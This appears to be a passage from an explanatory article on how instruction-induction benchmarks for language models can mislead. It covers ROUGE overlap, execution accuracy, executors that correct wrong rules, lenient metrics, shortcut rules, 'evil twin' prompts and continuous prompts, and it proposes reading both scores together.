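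Such lists can also delete words that matter. Ramati and colleagues used the English list from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. That list includes "not", so "Extract the words starting with a given letter" and "Extract the words not starting with a given letter" become identical.

Inverse document frequency weighting, which gives rare words more weight, handles both cases better. When the weights are calculated over the 22 published instructions, the empty instruction's recall on Antonyms falls to about 12%. The word "not" gets a high weight because it occurs in only one of those instructions, so an extra "not" should lower the score substantially, provided the score includes precision.

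### What a rising ROUGE score can mean

InSPEcT's best descriptions reached ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9 with function words removed. Ramati and colleagues trained 12 continuous prompts per task and saved versions during training so they could compare weak prompts with strong ones. Descriptions generally scored higher when the model did the task more accurately with the continuous prompt. The exception was Llama 3, one of the two models, for which scores dropped slightly among the most accurate prompts. They attribute this drop to the shortest prompts.

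The accuracy here was measured with the continuous prompt. The experiment didn't test how well a model does when it follows the description instead, so it doesn't show that descriptions with higher ROUGE scores work better as instructions. Ramati and colleagues caution that the descriptions don't necessarily lead the model to produce the labels as the original prompts do.

The trend suggests that ROUGE-1 was measuring something about the task, since format alone probably wouldn't improve along with accuracy. But it could have been measuring little more than the labels. Training adjusts a continuous prompt until the model produces the right labels, so the label words may become easier to extract as accuracy rises. One reference for the news task is "Which topic is this article about? World, Sports, Business, Technology". Excluding function words, four of its six words are labels.

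One of InSPEcT's descriptions for that task was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?". It doesn't mention an article or give an instruction, but its word-level F1 against this reference is 0.80. A capable model could probably still guess what the list was for and use it to sort news stories.

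## Wrong instructions that pass when followed

A wrong instruction can score high on execution accuracy because the executor corrects it or responds to unrelated wording, because the metric gives credit for wrong outputs, or because no test input exposes the mistake.

### An executor that corrects the instruction

For Pluralization, InstructGPT most often wrote the instruction "Add 's' to the end of each word", which made up 24% of its attempts. The rule is wrong for nouns such as *baby*, but Honovich and colleagues found that the executor often wrote the correct plural anyway, such as "lives" for "life".

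The table shows what happens to five nouns if someone follows the instruction to the letter.

| Input | Literal answer | Correct plural | Literal answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cats | cats | Yes |
| dog | dogs | dogs | Yes |
| life | lifes | lives | No |
| box | boxs | boxes | No |
| child | childs | children | No |

An executor that follows the instruction literally gets two of the five nouns right, an accuracy of 0.40. An executor that corrects the other three answers scores 1.00. It would score the same with "Write the plural form of the word", so on these nouns its execution accuracy can't distinguish the wrong instruction from the right one.

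More generally, suppose the literal rule is right on a share *a* of the test inputs, and the executor corrects a share *r* of the rest:

Accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If the rule is right for 80% of the nouns and the executor corrects 90% of the others, accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98. A score of 0.90 could come from a rule that is right 90% of the time and an executor that corrects nothing, or from a rule that is right half the time and an executor that corrects 80% of the rule's mistakes. Honovich and colleagues give only one example of a corrected plural, so their results don't provide a value for *r*.

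They don't test why the executor makes these corrections either. Perhaps a noun and "add s" are enough to suggest plurals, and "lives" is a far more common word than "lifes". A fluent English speaker might make the same correction without noticing, but a learner would write "childs" and would not find out from the instruction that irregular plurals exist. Some of InstructGPT's other attempts, such as "Add -s to the end of each word to make it plural", are easier to defend because they name the goal, although the method is still wrong.

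The executor didn't correct every bad instruction. For Antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input", and the executor spelled the words backwards instead of giving their opposites. *r* therefore depends on the instruction, so a researcher can't measure it once and adjust every score by the same amount.

### Unrelated text that sets off the right behaviour

In the Passivization task, the executor has to turn "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist was supported by the authors". Nearly all of InstructGPT's instructions for this task (98%) said to reverse the order of the subject and the object. Following that literally gives "The scientist supported the authors", which is still active and reverses who supported whom. The instruction gets the word order right but doesn't mention changing the verb or adding "by", which every passive in this task needs,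 so an executor that follows it exactly will score 0.

GPT-3's most common instruction for the task of rewriting sentences in the passive was "The friend wrote the following output:", which made up 24% of its attempts. This doesn't describe a task, and it was also GPT-3's most common instruction for Sentence Similarity, where the right answer is a rating from 0 to 5. Yet it apparently led the executor to rephrase many of the first task's inputs in the passive, which would explain how GPT-3 outscored InstructGPT on that task.

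The executor was given no examples during this test, so its passives can only have come from its default behavior. Someone asked to produce an "output" from a complete sentence, with no other guidance, might well reword it, and the passive is an obvious way to reword a sentence as simple as "The artist introduced the scientist." This is a guess, but it would explain why the same text worked for Passivization and was useless for almost every other task. An empty instruction can pass if the executor already does the task by default.

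The ranking also puts InstructGPT below GPT-3, even though InstructGPT's instruction is closer to the truth. A reader would learn from it that the subject and the object change places, but would learn nothing about the task from GPT-3's instruction.

### Wrong outputs that earn marks

A lenient metric can give credit even when the executor does the wrong thing. Formality is scored by counting the words shared with a reference answer, so an executor that copies its input unchanged can still earn marks. The table gives the scores for this copying, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. The sentence pairs are examples published by Honovich and colleagues.

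| Input | Reference answer | F1 for copying the input |
|---|---|---|
| I can't stand his temper. | I cannot tolerate his temper. | 0.60 |
| Please call once you get there. | Please call upon your arrival. | 0.36 |
| Sorry I messed up. | I apologise for my wrongdoings. | 0.22 |
| As soon as you can. | At your earliest convenience. | 0 |

The average is about 0.30, so "Repeat the sentence" would score 30% on these four pairs without making anything more formal. InstructGPT scored 56% on the task after seeing five examples. An instruction with no useful content can therefore score about half as high as a correct one.

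Copying also earns credit in Cause Selection, where always choosing the first sentence is right half the time. GPT-3 did no better on this task, scoring 47% from five examples.

The Rhymes metric may have a worse problem, because it checks whether the answer belongs to the input's rhyming group, a set of words that rhyme with one another, and the input is itself in that group. "Repeat the word" would score 100% unless the software excludes the input, which the published description doesn't mention. The Synonyms metric accepts any answer that contains the expected word, so "List thirty words connected with the input" would often pass, even though many of the thirty would not be synonyms.

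Adding test inputs doesn't fix any of this. A larger sample only measures the inflated score more precisely.

### Shortcut rules

A *shortcut rule* differs from the intended rule but gives the same answers on the available examples, so it can pass even when the executor follows it exactly.

Suppose the task is to write the larger of two animals, and the induced instruction is to write the one with the longer name. The first four rows below are the test set.

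| Input | Larger animal | Longer name |
|---|---|---|
| elephant, cat | elephant | elephant |
| frog, crocodile | crocodile | crocodile |
| horse, bee | horse | horse |
| mouse, giraffe | giraffe | giraffe |
| *Added:* cow, butterfly | cow | butterfly |

The shortcut scores 4 out of 4 on the original test. Adding "gorilla, rat" would not distinguish the two rules, because both give "gorilla". The pair "cow, butterfly" does distinguish them, because the larger animal has the shorter name.

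If the two rules disagree on a share *d* of all inputs, the chance that a random test set of *N* inputs includes at least one disagreement is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*. With *d* = 0.05, that chance is over 99% for 100 inputs but only 56% for the 16 inputs in Common Concept. With *d* = 0.01, it is 63% even for 100 inputs.

People can miss a wrong instruction even when the test inputs expose it. A shortcut that is wrong on 5% of inputs will score about 0.95, and people who see that score usually conclude that the instruction is right and the executor made a few mistakes. The failures look like noise unless somebody reads them and sees what they have in common.

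Random sampling also can't turn up inputs that aren't in the data. For example, if the bigger number always comes first in the Difference data, then "subtract the second number from the first" and "subtract the smaller number from the bigger" give the same answer on every item, however many items there are.

Researchers have started to look for shortcuts in newer models by grading the rule as well as the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. Models produced the new grid and stated their rule in words, and people graded the rules by hand. The stated rules almost always matched the models' grids, whether or not the grids were correct. A correct grid with a wrong rule is therefore fairly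 good evidence that the model used a shortcut, rather than that it solved the puzzle as intended and described its rule badly.

### Misleading prompts, for models and for people

The corrected plurals and accidental passives could be quirks of one executor. Webson and Pavlick tested the problem more directly by giving models deliberately wrong prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With no examples to learn from, T0++, a model trained on hundreds of written prompts, was right 78% of the time when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?" Its accuracy was the same when "Are we justified in saying" replaced the misleading question.

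All the test sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. The model scored about 25 points higher because it did a task that the prompt never mentioned. Given an irrelevant remark about Middle English losing its inflections, it still scored 72%.

Prompts that contained only the two sentences generally did much worse than irrelevant prompts, so adding some text helped even if its meaning mattered little. The answer words mattered far more. With ALBERT, a small model trained on 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points. A misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers often beat a proper question with "cat" and "dog". The words "yes" and "no" already suggest that the task is to confirm or deny something, and a pair of sentences suggests what. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports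 that the accuracy of instruction-trained models also drops significantly when the answer options are labeled in a different style, even though the meaning stays the same.

People given the remark about inflections scored 79% in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), though Webson and Pavlick had thought it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with it. The 2023 study used easier sentence pairs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but people clearly could guess the task. On the same items, T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 scored 75%.

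People behaved differently when the instruction was misleading instead of irrelevant. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the usual task had opposite answers. One prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, whereas the usual task was to judge whether one followed from the other. On that prompt, people answered the question asked, so they scored 0 on the usual task. T0++ and GPT-4 ignored the question every time and scored 100%, while GPT-3.5 and another model, Flan-T5, scored 60%. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models, though its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

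Human executors would therefore prevent only some of the false passes in execution accuracy. They would obey an instruction that clearly asks for the wrong task, so that instruction would fail. But given an empty instruction and a suggestive input, they would often do the obvious task, just as the models did. Judging whether one sentence follows from another may be unusually easy to guess, as Webson and colleagues acknowledge, whereas few people given only an active sentence would make it passive.

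### Newer models and reversed instructions

The models in those studies are now old. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model a task with a normal instruction, then changed only the instruction so that it asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. They scored both sets of answers against the ordinary answer key, so the second score is the execution accuracy of a wrong instruction.

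The table gives both accuracies for reading-comprehension questions (RACE-M) and film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes), averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Model size | RACE-M, normal instruction | RACE-M, "choose a wrong option" | Reviews, normal instruction | Reviews, "give the opposite sentiment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 69.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% | 75.3% |
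| 4B | 90.6% | 74.9% | 89.1% | 37.9% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 24.6% | 90.4% | 48.7% |
| 27B | 95.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 14.0% |

When the smallest model followed the instructions, execution accuracy barely differed between an instruction and its opposite, and on film reviews the opposite scored slightly higher. With the largest model, the wrong instruction clearly failed on both tasks. Its 14.0% on reviews overstates the problem, because a model that misjudges a review and then reverses its answer as instructed gives the right label.

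Farajidizaji and Raina correct for this by counting only the items a model got right under the normal instruction. Their *failure rate* is the share of those items on which the model still gives the ordinary answer after being told not to. It falls from 95.7% in the smallest model to 4.2% in the largest on RACE-M, and from 93.6% to 8.6% on the film reviews.

Larger models didn't do better on every task. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9B to 17.7% at 27B, although the larger model was better at the arithmetic. Wording also mattered a lot at intermediate sizes. On financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three instructions with the same meaning, so it evidently followed some wordings and not others.

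These tests cover one model family with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the largest current models have far more than 27B parameters. Still, the trend suggests that a capable executor will usually expose an instruction that plainly asks for the wrong thing.

It is weaker evidence about instructions like "Add 's' to the end of each word". A model can tell from "Intentionally select an incorrect option" that the user wants something unusual, so following it literally is also the best guess at what the user wants. But the "Add 's'" instruction looks like a careless description of something ordinary, and a more capable model might correct it more often. None of these studies measures whether that happens.

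### Prompts that people can't read

A prompt can be effective without being a sentence. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts and searched for replacements that made a model respond in the same way. For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "cation of stars efect". They call these strings *evil twins* because the strings act like the original prompts but make no sense to people.

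To measure how closely two prompts match, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the responses. The model writes responses *d* to the original prompt *p*\*, and the divergence is the average loss in log probability when the substitute *p* replaces it:

Divergence = average of [log *P*(*d* | *p*\*) − log *P*(*d* | *p*)]

A divergence of 0 means identical behaviour. The garbled string about stars had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 tried to reconstruct the prompt from the same responses and wrote "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical response to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. Across the 100 prompts, the best search methods beat GPT-4's readable version more than nine times out of ten.

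GPT-4's question is still a sound paraphrase, and a person would find it far more informative. The measure is very sensitive to small changes in how the model phrases its responses, and switching between a question and a command can easily cause such changes. It is therefore a good test of whether two prompts are interchangeable, but a poor test of whether they mean the same thing.

Many of the twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues ran all 100 on a range of models and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original prompt. The response got the top rating for 75 of the twins on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The twins are less reliable on models other than the one used in the search, but they aren't simply quirks of that model. All these models have since been superseded.

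Parts of the strings are also meaningful, such as "of stars". Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed 208 machine-made prompts of ten tokens each, which made a model produce a particular text. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output. The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually led naturally into the text that followed. Some of the other tokens were keywords loosely connected to the output, which could be replaced only by related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace.

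A garbled prompt may thus work partly because it contains a few meaningful words in roughly the right place. These words may help a reader interpret the prompt, but they don't amount to an instruction. "Opposite" and "word" could come from a correct description of Antonyms or from a description of something else.

Both studies looked for a prompt that reproduces the response to one request. An induced instruction has to work on many new inputs, which is harder. These results therefore show that unreadable text can control a model, but not how often a search for task instructions would produce such text.

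### Continuous prompts that seem to describe another task

Success is least tied to readable meaning in continuous prompts, the trained lists of numbers that InSPEcT is meant to put into words. These replace the vectors that a language model normally makes from the tokens of a written prompt. One way to read a continuous prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the token whose own vector is closest.

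Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this reading can be almost anything. They trained prompts for two goals at once, good performance on a task and closeness to a text of their choice:

Total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

The weight γ sets how much the second goal counts. The experiments used five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection. On four of the tasks, the nearest text matched the chosen one with a word-level F1 of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by 2% or less compared with a prompt trained for the task alone. On the fifth, a task about question types, F1 was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

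The nearest text to one prompt for sorting news stories into topics was, word for word, an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion, yet the prompt sorted 89.2% of the stories correctly. The paper argues that the nearest text could even contradict the task, so that a prompt for identifying sentiment would read as an instruction to flip it. Prompts whose nearest text described the right task did no better, losing 1.6% of accuracy on average, compared with about 1.4% for prompts with irrelevant texts.

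This happens mostly because each token has a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other token, so infinitely many continuous prompts correspond to the same text. Small movements within a region don't change the text, but they can change what the model does, because every later layer builds on these vectors. In the experiments, larger models lost less accuracy. The largest version of GPT-2 lost 0.2%, and the smallest lost 1.2%.

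However, the model in these experiments received the trained vectors, not the text used to label them. If someone typed in the sentence about combining two facts, the model would receive the ordinary vectors for those words, and there is no reason to expect it to sort news. The result is therefore not a false pass under execution accuracy, which is measured by giving the model the text that people read.

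A text doesn't necessarily describe a task just because it came from a prompt that does the task well. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants. The text nearest to that prompt might describe a fair ranking while the prompt itself discriminates against a minority group. A customer who read the text and tried a few cases might not notice the discrimination.

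### If the prompt only has to work

Someone who only wants an effective prompt, as Zhou and colleagues do, can reasonably reply that most of these cases aren't errors. If "Add 's'" makes the executor write correct plurals, or a sentence about a friend makes it write good passives, the user has what they need, whatever the instruction means. On this view, execution accuracy correctly measured whether the instructions worked, and the mistake was to treat it as a measure of whether they described the task.

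The reply is right about corrected instructions and accidental triggers, as long as the user keeps the same executor. A different model may take "Add 's'" literally, just as Claude 3 Haiku failed on many strings that worked on Gemini Pro. Even an upgrade from the same company could change the result, so the user would have to test the prompt again.

The case for judging instructions only by whether they produce right answers is less convincing for shortcut rules. If the task is to choose the larger animal, "Write the animal with the longer name" works only when the inputs resemble the test set. Given a cow and a butterfly, it produces the wrong answer. Someone who understood the instruction could have predicted that failure, so its meaning matters in practice even to people who only want right answers.

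The reply doesn't apply when the metric is lenient. If the task is to make a sentence formal, a lenient metric may give a high score to an instruction that only makes the executor copy the informal sentence. That instruction describes the task wrongly and doesn't work as a prompt, so it helps neither a user who wants formal English nor a reader who wants to learn what the task was.

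## Correct instructions that fail when followed

When the task was to give a word's opposite, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input" and another 11% were "Reverse the word". The executor followed them literally and reversed the letters. This would turn *won* into "now", but the answer key has "lost".

It is debatable whether the resulting low score is a false failure. Honovich and colleagues note that "reverse" could mean reversing the word's meaning. InstructGPT got 83% of the opposites right when it was given five examples, so it had probably worked out the task and used "reverse" in that sense. Anyone who read the instruction beside *won → lost* would understand it at once.

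The person or model following the instruction doesn't see the examples. Most people given only "Reverse the input" and the word *won* would probably spell the word backwards or ask what the instruction meant. An instruction is correct only if its ordinary meaning identifies the task, and this one's doesn't. The low score is therefore a fair measure of the instruction, though it understates what the model had worked out.

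This one judgment affects InstructGPT's average for the whole benchmark. Suppose the two "reverse" instructions scored 0 but would have scored 83 if the executor had read them the other way. The average over the 24 tasks would rise by 0.71 × 83 / 24, or about 2.5 points, from 43.6 to about 46.

Other failures are clearer because nothing is wrong with the instruction's meaning. For a correct instruction, accuracy is roughly a product of three probabilities:

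Accuracy ≈ P(executor reads it as intended) × P(executor then does the task right) × P(metric accepts the form of the answer)

With values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, a correct instruction scores only 0.68.

### Executors that can't do the task

The clearest evidence that ability matters comes from giving many models the same text. *Strategy-Induct* tested models on a letter-shifting cipher, using seven-letter words and shifts of 1 to 25 places, and in one condition gave them all the same short phrases describing the task.

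| Executor | Words decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

When Mistral Nemo follows the instructions, a good description of this task and a useless one would both score about 0. When the shift was ten places, GPT-4o often got the positions of *s* and *t* in the alphabet wrong, an error no reader would blame on the instruction.

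The gold instructions for the 24-task benchmark should show this problem, because people had checked that they were correct. But Zhou and colleagues and Honovich and colleagues both plot the scores for individual tasks without printing the values, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the problem affects each task.

InstructGPT's accuracy when given five examples is a rough guide to which tasks might have correct instructions that fail when followed. It was below 80% on nine tasks that at least four in five annotators could describe. The lowest scores were 12% for Synonyms and 15% each for Common Concept and Sentence Similarity. Sentence Similarity has six possible ratings, so random guessing would score about 17%.

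These figures don't prove that the executor would fail with a correct instruction. Second Letter is also among the nine, at 34%, but InstructGPT reached 87% on it with a good instruction. The low score on Sentence Similarity is partly due to the scoring method. The key rounds each rating to a whole number, and an executor that answers 3 instead of 4 gets no more credit than one that answers 0.

### Good rules, poorly applied

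To separate a bad rule from a bad follower, researchers can have a program apply the rule. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, had GPT-4 infer rules from examples, then compared how well a program and GPT-4 itself applied them to new inputs. They used four sets of problems:

- ACRE asks which objects set off a machine.
- MiniSCAN translates commands in made-up words into sequences of colours.
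- List Functions changes one list of numbers into another.
- MiniARC changes one small grid of colours into another.

| Dataset | Items right, program | Items right, GPT-4 | Tasks with every item right, program | Tasks with every item right, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
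| MiniARC | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

On MiniSCAN, a program applying GPT-4's rules got every answer right on 85 of the 100 tasks. GPT-4 made at least one mistake on every task when it applied the rules itself, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help.

The fall from 85 to 0 looks worse than it is because each task has ten test items. An executor that gets 67.6% of items right, with errors spread at random, would complete only 0.676^10, or 2%, of the tasks perfectly. It is more useful to compare where the errors fell. The program's errors were all in 15 tasks, as one would expect if a few rules were wrong, whereas GPT-4 made errors in every task, even those with rules known to work. This suggests that GPT-4 often failed to execute correct rules.

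List Functions is closer to instruction induction than MiniSCAN is, because its rules are in plain English rather than a formal grammar. The gap there is much smaller. The "program" was Python code that GPT-4 had written from the English rule. GPT-4 understood many of the rules well enough to turn them into working code, but made mistakes when it applied them directly. This is evidence against Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to understand the rules they propose.

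The comparison also favours the program somewhat. GPT-4 proposed several rules per task, and the experiment kept the one that worked best on the examples when the program applied it. The gap might have been narrower if the rules had been chosen by how well GPT-4 could follow them.

This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and newer models follow long procedures much better. *Complex Logical Instruction Generation* (2025) tests models such as GPT-5 and o3 with instructions made from computer programs. A simple example is to go through a list from left to right and return the negative numbers in order. Running the original program gives the right answer, so if the instruction describes the program correctly, a wrong answer is the executor's error.

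An executor can also lack knowledge that the writer took for granted. For one MiniARC puzzle, a person wrote a rule to slide the yellow squares down and remove any row they complete, much as in Tetris. People would understand this immediately, but GPT-4 received the grid as digits and couldn't follow the rule without knowing that 4 stood for yellow.

### Right answers in the wrong form

An executor that does the task can still lose marks for how it writes the answer. The benchmark's metrics allow some variation. For example, the Word in Context task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its key accepts three labels for each answer. But the table shows correct answers that would still lose marks under the published rules.

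| Task | Executor's answer | What the key accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | different meanings | "not the same", "no" or "false" | 0 |
| Sentence Similarity | 5 out of 5 | "5", "perfectly" or "5 - perfectly" | 0 |
| Sentiment Analysis | favourable | "positive" | 0 |
| Common Concept | They all involve oscillations | "involve oscillations" (F1) | 0.67 |

The instruction often causes the mismatch. "Decide whether the reviewer liked the film" describes Sentiment Analysis well, but a model following it is likely to answer "yes" or "no", and exact match scoring counts both as wrong. The published instruction avoids this by naming the labels "positive" and "negative".

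Examples show the expected format without anyone having to describe it. In the Number to Word task, which covers 0 to 9,999, British style ("one hundred and five") and American style ("one hundred five") differ for about 98% of the numbers. Five examples will almost certainly show which style the answer key uses, and InstructGPT scored 100% with them. The instruction "Write the number in English words" doesn't specify the style, so an executor that picked the wrong one could score about 2%.

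Whether this is a false failure depends on what the instruction is for. If another program has to read the labels, an instruction that omits them is incomplete. But for somebody who wants to know what the examples have in common, "whether the reviewer liked the film" contains everything important, and a score of 0 is wrong.

The grading procedure can also make any correct instruction fail. Honovich and colleagues keep only the first sentence of each reply. An executor that writes "Sure! The plural of cat is cats." would score 0, because the grader compares "sure!" with the answer key. InstructGPT usually answered briefly, but many later models begin with an explanation, so this procedure could give a better model a lower score.

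Asking o3-mini to work out a strategy before answering lowered its score on the cipher task. *Strategy-Induct* attributes the drop to answers in the wrong format. The table shows o3-mini's scores at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Short phrase alone | Strategy first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.6% | 72.2% |
| Medium | 97.4% | 31.2% |
| High | 98.4% | 24.6% |

More reasoning raised accuracy with the first prompt and lowered it sharply with the second. The wrong format plausibly explains the drop, since a model that decodes 98% of the words with one prompt is unlikely to lose that ability with another. Reading a few dozen of the rejected answers would show whether formatting was the cause.

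### Wording that changes the score but not the meaning

Two instructions can ask for the same thing in the same format and still score differently. The human instructions provide some evidence of this. On some tasks, the control instructions outscored the gold ones, even though the control set still included mistakes.

The executor must have performed better with some people's wording or choice of detail. Randomness between runs can't be the main cause, because the models always chose the most probable next token, so a repeated prompt should have produced nearly the same reply. Both sets of instructions also had the same test inputs.

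Zhou and colleagues measured how the wording of a phrase that encourages a model to reason before answering affects its accuracy. "Let's think step by step" raised InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Their search then found a longer version that also mentions making sure of the right answer, which scored 82.0%. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, the original phrase scored 40.7% and the longer version scored 43.0%.

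The gaps of 3.3 and 2.3 points are small compared with the effect of using either phrase at all. The longer version also isn't a pure paraphrase, because it adds words about getting the right answer. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a 2.3-point gap could easily be chance. The search picked the longer phrase because it suited InstructGPT, so the result is weak evidence of how much two ordinary paraphrases differ.

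An instruction's score can also depend on what else is in the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions their search had selected, InstructGPT did worse on Rhymes, Larger Animal and Second Letter. They suspect the search had overfitted the instructions to prompts without examples. Selecting instructions with the examples present gave similar or slightly better results, except on Rhymes.

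The effect of wording on current models is less clear. *Strategy-Induct* compared four prompting methods on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The best and worst were 9.0 points apart for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.8 for GPT-4o and 2.4 for o3-mini at high effort. Those methods differ in content as well as wording, so scores for paraphrases would probably differ by less on average. But an average over 23 tasks can hide large changes on one of them, and none of these models is current.

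In a 2026 study by Farajidizaji and Raina, a 9B model followed some versions of a reversed instruction but not others with the same meaning. Strong models may be insensitive to wording on familiar tasks but still affected by small differences in unusual requests.

### What averaging can and can't fix

When two correct instructions for the same task score differently, the difference may come from how the executor responds to their wording. If "Give the plural" scores 0.97 and "State the noun in its plural form" scores 0.92, the first is the better prompt for that executor, but it isn't a more accurate description of the task.

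This matters less when researchers compare systems, because each system writes many instructions and some of the chance effects of wording cancel out. Suppose wording shifts an instruction's accuracy with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The average accuracy of 100 independently worded instructions would then have a standard deviation of about 10/√100, or 1 point.

The instructions are rarely that independent, however, because models repeat themselves. If a share *p* of the instructions have the same text, they all share the same luck. The effective number of independent instructions is:

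*n*_eff = 1 / Σ*p*², summed over the different texts

For Antonyms, InstructGPT's shares were 0.60 and 0.11. Even if the other 29 instructions in every 100 were all different, *n*_eff would be only 2.7, so the average could move by about 6 points. For Passivization, where 98% of the instructions meant the same thing, *n*_eff is barely above 1. Averaging over the 24 tasks helps more, since each task has different instructions.

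Averaging can't remove a bias that always favours the same system. Using one model as both author and executor could introduce such a bias, because the model may respond best to its own style of writing. The made-up scores below illustrate this.

| Author | Followed by model A | Followed by model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 74 | 66 | 70 |

Models A and B write equally good instructions on average, but A's score 6 points higher than B's when A is the only executor and 6 points lower when B is. Testing more instructions from each model wouldn't change that. Having every model follow every model's instructions reveals the problem, because each does better than expected on its own.

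This risk applies to Honovich and colleagues' main result, because InstructGPT followed both its own instructions and those written by people. If it favoured its own style, its score of 65.7% of human performance is too high. They didn't measure any such bias.

The limited evidence suggests that models don't always perform best with their own instructions. The model that misread "Reverse the input" had written that instruction itself, and GPT-4 was bad at applying its own MiniSCAN rules. In *Strategy-Induct*, GPT-4o gained about 1 point more from Mistral Large 2's instructions than from its own, and about 2 points more from Gemini 2.0 Pro's. At low and medium effort, o3-mini also gained more from Llama 3.1 405B's instructions than from its own.

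Those gains don't rule out a bias. The other models may have written better instructions, so GPT-4o's could have benefited slightly from a bias and still scored lower. The largest difference is also only about 2 points, or about a dozen questions.

Testing instructions with only one outside executor can give a misleading result. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's instructions helped most of the models that followed them but made Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite perform worse, possibly because the steps were too complicated for a small model. A researcher who had used only Flash Lite would have concluded that Flash Thinking wrote bad instructions.

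## Using both scores together

An instruction's two scores are more informative together than alone, because many errors that inflate one have little effect on the other. In the table, "high" means close to the score of a known correct instruction for the same task, and "low" means close to the score of an empty instruction.

| Similarity | Execution accuracy | What it suggests | What else could explain it | What to check next | Known case |
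|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The instruction describes the task and works | A small error that no test input exposes, or that the executor corrects | Inputs on which the closest rival rule gives a different answer | "Write the first letter of each word." |
| High | Low | The format or subject is right, but the decisive part is wrong or missing | The executor can't do the task, or the metric rejects good answers | How the gold instruction scores with the same executor | "Write an output for every input" |
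| Low | High | A correct instruction in unusual words | The executor guesses the task, or the metric is lenient | How an empty instruction scores, and what a reader takes the text to mean | "The friend wrote the following output:" |
| Low | Low | The instruction describes another task | Ambiguous wording, or a correct paraphrase and a weak executor | The text beside its examples, then a stronger executor | "Reverse the input" |

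All four cases come from Honovich and colleagues. They don't publish scores for single instructions, so the placements are based on what they report about each task. "Write an output for every input" has high similarity only compared with other sentences that have no content. Even the first case needs a check, because someone who followed its instruction on a two-word input would write two letters.

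### How often rules and outputs disagree

Two studies come close to counting these combinations, although they judge rules by meaning instead of word overlap. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, people checked whether the rules OpenAI's o3 stated for 480 grid puzzles were the intended ones. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had to infer how one list of numbers turns into another. It condensed 64 guesses into eight rules and wrote programs from them, and a model judged whether any of the eight matched the true rule.

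The table gives each combination as a share of all attempts, calculated from the published results. The rows for o3 don't add up to 100% because some rules were missing or unclear.

| Test | Right rule, right output | Wrong rule, right output | Right rule, wrong output | Wrong rule, wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, puzzles as text | 55% | 21% | 2% | 21% |
| o3, puzzles as images | 20% | 9% | 20% | 45% |
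| GPT-4o, number lists | 33% | 29% | 1% | 37% |

When o3 received the puzzles as text, 27% of its correct grids came with a wrong rule, meaning one that was plainly incorrect or that fit the examples through an unintended pattern. When it received them as images, it stated the intended rule for about 40% of the puzzles but produced a wrong grid for about half of those, so scoring the grids alone would have understated how many rules it had found.

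The number-list results show that passing a single test input is weak evidence that a program has the right rule. Parab and colleagues tested each trial's programs on one new list, and 45.4% of the programs that passed didn't match the true rule. In about a quarter of the successful trials, no program had reproduced all the training examples.

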